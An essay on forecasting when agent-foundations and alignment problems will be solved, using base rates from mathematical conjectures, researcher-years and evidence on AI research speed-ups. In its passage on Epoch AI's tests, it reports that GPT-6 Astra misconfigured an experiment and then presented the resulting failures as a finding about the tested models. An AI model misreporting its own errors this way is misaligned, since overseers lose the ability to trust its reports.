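In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss AI safety and drew on a whiteboard when they expected AGI to arrive. They then tried to do the same for a solution to alignment. *Safety timelines* (Apart Research, 2022) reports that very few had ever analysed when alignment would be solved, and that the few who gave an answer "ended at 15 years hence, in 2037". The post does not say how many people answered.

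Apart Research, an AI safety group, then drew a bell curve centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years. It compared this with a public forecast for an early form of AGI and calculated a 58.73% chance that a solution to alignment would come first. Apart Research notes in a footnote that the curve is only an illustration. The curve implies a 7% chance that someone had solved alignment before the meeting. Centring it on 2037 is also odd if that was the latest date anyone gave.

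The post is more useful for defining a solution. It suggests asking fifteen recognised experts how confident they are that a proposed method would make advanced AI increase human flourishing. The method would pass if their average confidence exceeded a threshold, such as 85%. Researchers could check whether a method passed this test, although the experts could all be wrong. One reader proposed starting instead from a base rate for how long similar research projects had taken after receiving government grants. Apart Research replied that it was already looking at how long mathematical problems had taken to solve.

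In a later survey, alignment researchers said whether they agreed that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, but they did not predict dates. The most common answer was "somewhat disagree". Agent foundations is only a small part of alignment research, so someone could expect a theory of logical counterfactuals by 2030 and still think that alignment as a whole will come too late. Someone could also expect engineers to solve alignment without any such theory.

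### Optimism in a small sample

Every dated research forecast here that has come due was too optimistic, but there are very few of them. Suppose Wentworth's dates for the algorithms, the core concepts and the field's new roadmap were all medians, so that each had a 50% chance of being too early. If the three were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would be too early on all of them one time in eight. But all three relied heavily on progress in the theory of abstraction, so they were not independent. If a single delay there was enough to make all three dates too early, the chance was one in two.

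Published dates are probably earlier than those a wider group would give, because people who think the core concepts are a century away have little reason to write a plan for finding them, or to work in the field at all. Organisations also have a reason to sound hopeful when they need money. Soares's "steady progress" appeared in an appeal for $1 million, though he admitted in the same passage that he was disappointed.

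Other kinds of selection distort the record too. Someone whose plan collapses in the first year has no reason to keep writing annual posts about it, so plans with long public records are likely to be the more successful ones. A researcher who reports missed targets every year will also look like a worse forecaster than a colleague who never states targets.

Whether a forecast succeeds depends at least as much on the choice of target as on the forecaster's optimism. Wentworth's failed forecasts were about working software, a finished set of concepts and agreement among other researchers. If he had predicted in 2021 that by the end of 2023 he would have a theorem showing when two minds must summarise a system in the same way, the same two years of work would have counted as a success.

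## Whether these records tell us how fast the field will advance

Wentworth's theorem about natural latents is ordinary mathematics, so a forecaster in 2021 could reasonably have used the records of past conjectures to try to predict when it would be proved. Those records are much less useful for predicting when researchers will agree on what abstraction is. Most forecasts for agent foundations fall between these two cases.

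### The case for using the mathematical record

Bergal suggests that, to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI resemble mathematical problems, the time people took to solve the mathematical ones may help in forming a prior. Agent foundations resembles mathematics in that its results are theorems, people with mathematical training prove them, and the proofs draw on established work. The proof that FairBots cooperate uses a theorem from 1955, and reflective oracles answered a question that game theorists had posed in 1993. People have answered the field's formal questions as posed at a rate of about 1.1% a year, close to Hisano and Sornette's 1%, although the 1.1% is based on only two answers.

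A weak prior is also better than none. Suppose one forecaster has no idea whether a problem will be solved within ten years and says 50%, while another borrows 10% from the mathematical record. A forecaster's average Brier score worsens by the square of the gap between the stated chance and the true one, so the 10% forecast does better whenever the true chance is below 30%. If the true chance is 20%, the penalty is 0.01 for the 10% forecast and 0.09 for the 50% forecast. Wentworth's odds in 2021 implied a chance of more than 40% that he would finish his whole plan within ten years, so replacing an insider's estimate with a borrowed rate changes the forecast a great deal.

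### Problems that nobody has stated exactly

Every conjecture on the lists had a statement to prove or refute, but many questions in agent foundations do not. For example, Levine discusses what it means for a machine to have a goal. In economics, a goal is a utility function, which scores each possible course of events, and the agent tries to maximize the expected score. In theoretical neuroscience, a goal can be a probability distribution over what the agent will observe. A person who strongly expects to observe a normal body temperature, for instance, would find a chill unexpected and dress more warmly. Taking logarithms of the probabilities turns them into a utility function, so the two accounts overlap, but the neuroscientists' agent also values information for its own sake. Levine treats both accounts as a start on a definition. Both are exact, but there is no agreed way to choose between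 them.

A forecaster can partly meet this objection by estimating separately how long it will take to find an accepted statement of a problem and how long it will then take to solve it. The conjecture records apply only to the second period. The first needs its own reference class, and few cases are well documented. In 1900 Hilbert asked for axioms for probability, and Andrey Kolmogorov published the standard ones in 1933. In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical method of deciding which logical formulas are valid, and by 1936 Turing had defined "mechanical method" precisely. Shannon's account of ideal chess came 114 years after Poe's essay.

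The median of those three waits is 33 years. But like the 18 solved problems in *New Scientist*, these cases include only successes. Nobody keeps a list of the intuitive ideas that people tried and failed to make exact, and including them would make the typical wait longer, perhaps much longer.

### Few researchers, and no agreed judge

Progress on a single problem depends on how many people work on that problem, and most famous conjectures may have only a handful of people seriously working on them at any time. This weakens another objection to the comparison, that mathematics is a large profession while agent foundations has a few dozen people. Hisano and Sornette's data are consistent with a steady number of mathematicians per conjecture, but nobody has measured that number.

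Neglect also means that a problem gets fewer attempts each year, but easy steps may remain that a larger group would already have taken. Such steps probably contributed to Claude's success with the integer-sequence conjectures in 2026. Having so few researchers makes the field's pace erratic. Four of the six major results came from people connected with one organisation over about two years, and a constant rate cannot represent a burst like that.

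Disagreement about what counts as success is harder to overcome. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* describes decades of debate without a consensus, and criticises an author for declaring causal decision theory right without any formal argument. It proposes to rebuild the subject on structural equation models, in which each variable is a function of its causes and random noise. Statisticians already use these models widely, so the proposal might supply a common language, though it might also become one more position in the dispute.

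The best a forecaster can do is predict opinion directly. Between 2009 and 2020, one-boxers rose from 40% to 44% of the philosophers who chose a side on Newcomb's problem. Even if that change was real and continued at the same pace, they would not reach two-thirds until the early 2080s. A straight line through two surveys is a poor forecast, but it suggests slower progress than the nine years philosophers took to produce causal decision theory's formulas.

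### Questions that change as people work on them

Researchers often make progress by replacing a question with one they can answer. Levine gives the example of inferring an agent's goals and beliefs from its behaviour. Nobody can recover both without further assumptions, because the same behaviour generally fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. Someone who walks past a restaurant, for instance, may dislike the food or may think the place is closed. Richens and Everitt therefore assumed that the observer already knows the agent's goal, and asked only about its beliefs.

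Their method relies on the points at which an agent changes its mind. Suppose that a doctor wants to cure as many patients as possible and has two treatments. The doctor believes that treatment A cures 80% of patients who lack a certain hidden condition and none who have it, while B works only on patients who have the condition. An experimenter raises the share of patients with the condition, tells the doctor the share each time, and watches for the switch from A to B. If the switch comes at two-thirds, the doctor must expect the same number of cures from each treatment there:

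0.8 × 1/3 = *x* × 2/3,

where *x* is the cure rate that the doctor expects from B. So *x* is 40%. Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost all cases of a broad class, enough experiments of this kind reveal a competent agent's whole causal model of whatever affects its goal. The agent's decision must not change the variables that the experimenter is asking about.

Someone who had forecast "a way to read an agent's beliefs from its behaviour" could count this as a success, but if they had meant goals and beliefs together, they would have to say that the task was impossible as stated. The problem of logical uncertainty may be narrowed in a similar way. One view in the field is that the fully general problem is about as hard as the major open problems of complexity theory, and that researchers should pick out the parts that matter for safe AI.

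A base rate can still be useful when the question changes, but the forecaster must fix the wording and the starting date before calculating anything.

### A forecast for the end of 2036

A worked example needs a checkable event. The one used here is that, by the end of 2036, two-thirds of the decision theorists who take a side in a published survey accept one exact theory of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about logical facts. Logical induction supplies the probabilities for such a theory but not a rule for choosing, and functional decision theory still lacks a general account of logical counterfactuals.

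The problem has several defensible starting dates. Mercier and colleagues still cite Hacking's 1967 paper, *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. Gaifman proposed a way to reason within a limited set of sentences in 2004, and MIRI put logical uncertainty and decision theory on the same agenda in 2014. The next table gives the chance of success within ten years of 2026 for each starting date. The third row uses Davidson's method with a first-trial probability of 1/118, which matches the record of conjectures.

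| Method | Open since 1967 | Open since 2004 | Open since 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of 0.01 a year | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Half-life of 117 years | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Davidson's method, starting at 1/118 | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| Gott's rule | 14% | 31% | 45% |

The answer from Gott's rule triples when the starting date moves from 1967 to 2014, although the problem is the same. Starting dates in between give intermediate answers. Mercier and colleagues also cite a 1983 paper by Daniel Garber on reasoners who do not know all the logical consequences of their beliefs, and starting from 1983 gives 19%.

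New data would change the forecast far less. Even if mathematicians settled the open conjectures Hisano and Sornette studied at ten times the usual rate for a year, the constant-rate forecast for 2036 would rise only from about 10% to 11%.

The starting date matters much less in Davidson's method because choosing a first-trial probability of 1/118 already assumes that such problems usually last a century, and another 47 years of failure barely alters that assumption. But the forecaster has to choose the probability. In the report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson found that it affected his forecast for artificial general intelligence more than any other input. His estimates for 2036 ranged from 1% to 28% as he varied the first-trial probability, the starting date and the unit of effort.

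Davidson also gave an initial weight of 10% to general AI being impossible. An accepted theory of decision could be impossible too, if people's demands on it conflict. Suppose a forecaster in 1967 gave that possibility the same 10% and otherwise assumed the constant rate. After 59 years without success, the weight on impossibility rises to 17%, and the forecast chance of success by 2036 falls from about 10% to 8%.

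The field's own history is closer in subject but gives an even wider range of estimates. The chance for one problem over ten years is about 46% at the field's rate for major results of any kind, and 11% at its rate for formal questions answered as posed. No problem in that history has had an answer that left no important part open, and applying Sevilla and Erdil's formula to those 196 problem-years without such an answer gives 5%. The event in this example is at least as demanding as an answer of that kind, so 46% is the wrong figure to use.

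### Counting researcher-years

Calendar years are a poor measure of how much work has been done in a field that hardly existed before 2010. By one informal estimate on an online forum, about four people a year worked publicly on agent foundations at MIRI over roughly the decade to 2021, or about 40 researcher-years in total. A group of twenty would do as much work in two years. Twenty is an assumption, but a modest one, since the field can plan a conference for 35 people.

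Twenty people working for a decade would raise the total from 40 researcher-years to 240. In Cotton-Barratt's model with α = 1, which amounts to applying Gott's rule to effort, the chance of success would then be 1 − 40/240, or 83%.

That is too high to believe, mostly because the estimate of 40 leaves out everyone outside MIRI, those inside it who worked privately, and all work since 2021. It also leaves out the philosophers and logicians who worked on the same questions from 1967 onwards. The next table adds guesses for some of these. The last column uses Cotton-Barratt's simpler alternative, with the problem's difficulty limited to between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years.

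| Past effort counted | Researcher-years so far | Chance by 2036, α = 1 | Chance by 2036, α = 0.5 | Chance by 2036, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's public staff for a decade | 40 | 83% | 59% | 13% |
| The same, plus ten people from 2022 to 2026 | 90 | 69% | 44% | 15% |
| The same, plus five philosophers or logicians a year since 1967 | About 390 | 34% | 19% | 7% |

Every figure assumes that all twenty people spend the whole decade on this problem. Agent foundations has many other problems, and if only four of the twenty worked on this one, the top row would be 50%, 29% and 0%. The last figure would be zero because 80 researcher-years is still below the lowest difficulty possible under the last model.

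The estimates range from 7% to 83% depending on who counts as a predecessor and whether the forecaster assumes a minimum difficulty. No study of past conjectures helps with either choice. Still, a forecast based on effort changes when people join or leave the field, which is a clear advantage over one based on years. MIRI's Agent Foundations team left in 2024, so a forecaster using this method could at least ask how many of its members still work on the subject full time.

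AI agents make the researcher-year an even less reliable unit. If an agent's hour were worth a researcher's hour, a run as large as OpenAI's four days on the Navier–Stokes problem would raise the total from MIRI's 40 researcher-years to 480. The model with α = 1 would then give a 92% chance of an accepted theory by the end of the week, and hardly anyone would bet at those odds. Agents working on an accepted theory of decision would lack the exact problem statement that the Navier–Stokes agents had.

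### How much faster proofs can help

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone finds the right exact statement of a problem and, once it exists, a 5% chance each year that someone proves what the theory needs. The chance of completing both steps within ten years is about 4%. If AI makes the proofs ten times faster, the chance rises to about 15%. Even instant proofs would raise it only to 18%, which is the chance that anyone finds the statement within ten years.

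The rates in the example are invented, but at any rates, the chance of a complete theory can't exceed the chance of finding the statement to be proved. AI that helps only with proofs could therefore make a complete theory several times more likely and still leave it improbable. If AI also doubled the yearly chance of finding the statement, this ceiling would rise to 33% in the example. So the forecast depends heavily on whether AI can help with formulation as well as proof.

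There is a good argument that automated proof can speed up the search for good definitions. Researchers judge a definition largely by what they can prove follows from it. Sawin and Demski's impossibility proof, for example, counted against Hutter and colleagues' candidate for logical uncertainty, and Garrabrant and colleagues made the case for their own criterion by proving how much followed from it. A system that proves or refutes such consequences in hours would let a researcher discard twenty bad definitions in the time it used to take to discard one.

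Software provides some evidence of how much AI can do when its work is quick to check. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes two large programming projects on which AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. An agent can write tests, change the program, run the tests and fix whatever fails, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. On a difficult machine-learning task, the agents made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. Redwood Research estimates that the tasks AI can complete half the time are about 20 times longer in easily checked software work than in METR's broader set of tasks, and that AI's taste and judgement are improving considerably more slowly than its general ability.

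A proof in Lean is about as easy to check as work can be. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a more recent measurement, also on work with a clear target. METR, which evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. Nobody has run the same experiment on a task such as "find a better definition of an agent", where it would be hard to tell when someone had finished.

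In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell accept that they would have to hand some work to AI if little time remained. But they think human understanding would still be the main bottleneck, because someone has to tell real progress from "slop". They therefore intend to keep working on foundations themselves until very late.

Wentworth asks why nearly every technical diagram, from an electronic circuit to a chart of software dependencies, consists of boxes joined by lines, and whether some theorem explains it. A reader replied that people can follow only a few causes at once. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, the reader said, because it would need too many arrows for anyone to understand. If the reader is right, the pattern comes largely from the limits of human understanding. An AI could then prove a correct theorem about why physical systems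 suit such diagrams without explaining the main reason people draw them that way. Levine describes a smaller case of the same problem, in which a tool correctly proves a weaker inequality than the mathematician had in mind.

Tests of AI on research work mostly support Wentworth's concern. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had not seen. Even with thousands of dollars of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. The leading models met 65% of the requirements, and did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models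 it was testing to finish, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer systems. None of the six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. On research tasks they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last weakness matters most for unformalised problems, since a model that cannot recognise the better of two reports is unlikely to do so with definitions.

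These tests are only indirect evidence about mathematics. Epoch AI's tasks include graphic design and data analysis, and none requires a definition or a proof. The gap may also be closing quickly. The best average was 65% in October, and Fable 5.2 scored about 82% in November. If the two rounds were equally hard, a forecaster should not assume that poor judgement will hold AI back for ten years. Redwood Research's trials used models from early 2026, which are already several releases old.

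The speed-up in mathematics therefore justifies a large increase in forecasts for questions that already have an exact statement. It justifies a smaller increase for an accepted theory, and how much smaller depends on how soon AI learns to judge definitions, a skill for which there is no long record. Acceptance also takes time, because even if a perfect theory arrived in 2030, philosophers would have to read it, argue about it and answer a survey by 2036.

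### What could be scored within a few years

Levine's paper, dated 13 September 2026, belongs to a public collection of open problems in mathematics for AI safety, and several of these problems would make good forecasting questions. One concerns the programs that cooperate by finding proofs about each other. Löb's theorem turns a proof of "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" into a proof of *S*. Levine asks how much longer the second proof must be, and whether someone can show that its length grows no faster than a fixed power of the first proof's length in one standard system of axioms. A proof of that bound with explicit constants would resolve the question as yes. A more modest question is whether anyone will publish a specific number *k* above which two FairBots limited to proofs of *k* symbols must cooperate.

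Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that an observer can ask the agent unlimited questions and see the exact probability of each action. Real observers see one action at a time, so Levine asks how many experiments they would need to recover the agent's causal model to a given accuracy, and suggests starting with models of two variables. A forecaster could put separate probabilities on solving the two-variable case and the general one.

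People and AI systems settled problems in the frozen set in *Formal Conjectures* at a rate of at least 11% a year, which is a reasonable starting point for such forecasts. Levine chose problems that a mathematician new to AI safety could attempt, which might make them easier than those in the frozen set. Some of Levine's problems leave part of the definition to the solver, which might make them harder.

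A fixed list of problems would be more informative than any single problem. Forecasters could copy thirty exactly stated questions from the field today and count how many had been solved after a year. The chance of two or more solutions would be about 4% if such questions are solved at a rate of 1% a year, and about 86% if the rate is 11%. One year would therefore be enough to show whether AI's speed-up had reached the formal side of agent foundations, provided that somebody tried the problems and recorded the failures.

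Forecasters could score the informal side by adding a second question to each problem, such as whether most members of a named panel will say, a year after a proof, that it changed what they work on. The two answers could easily differ. For example, someone might prove next year that FairBots cooperate above a definite *k*, but *k* might be so large that no real program could search that far.
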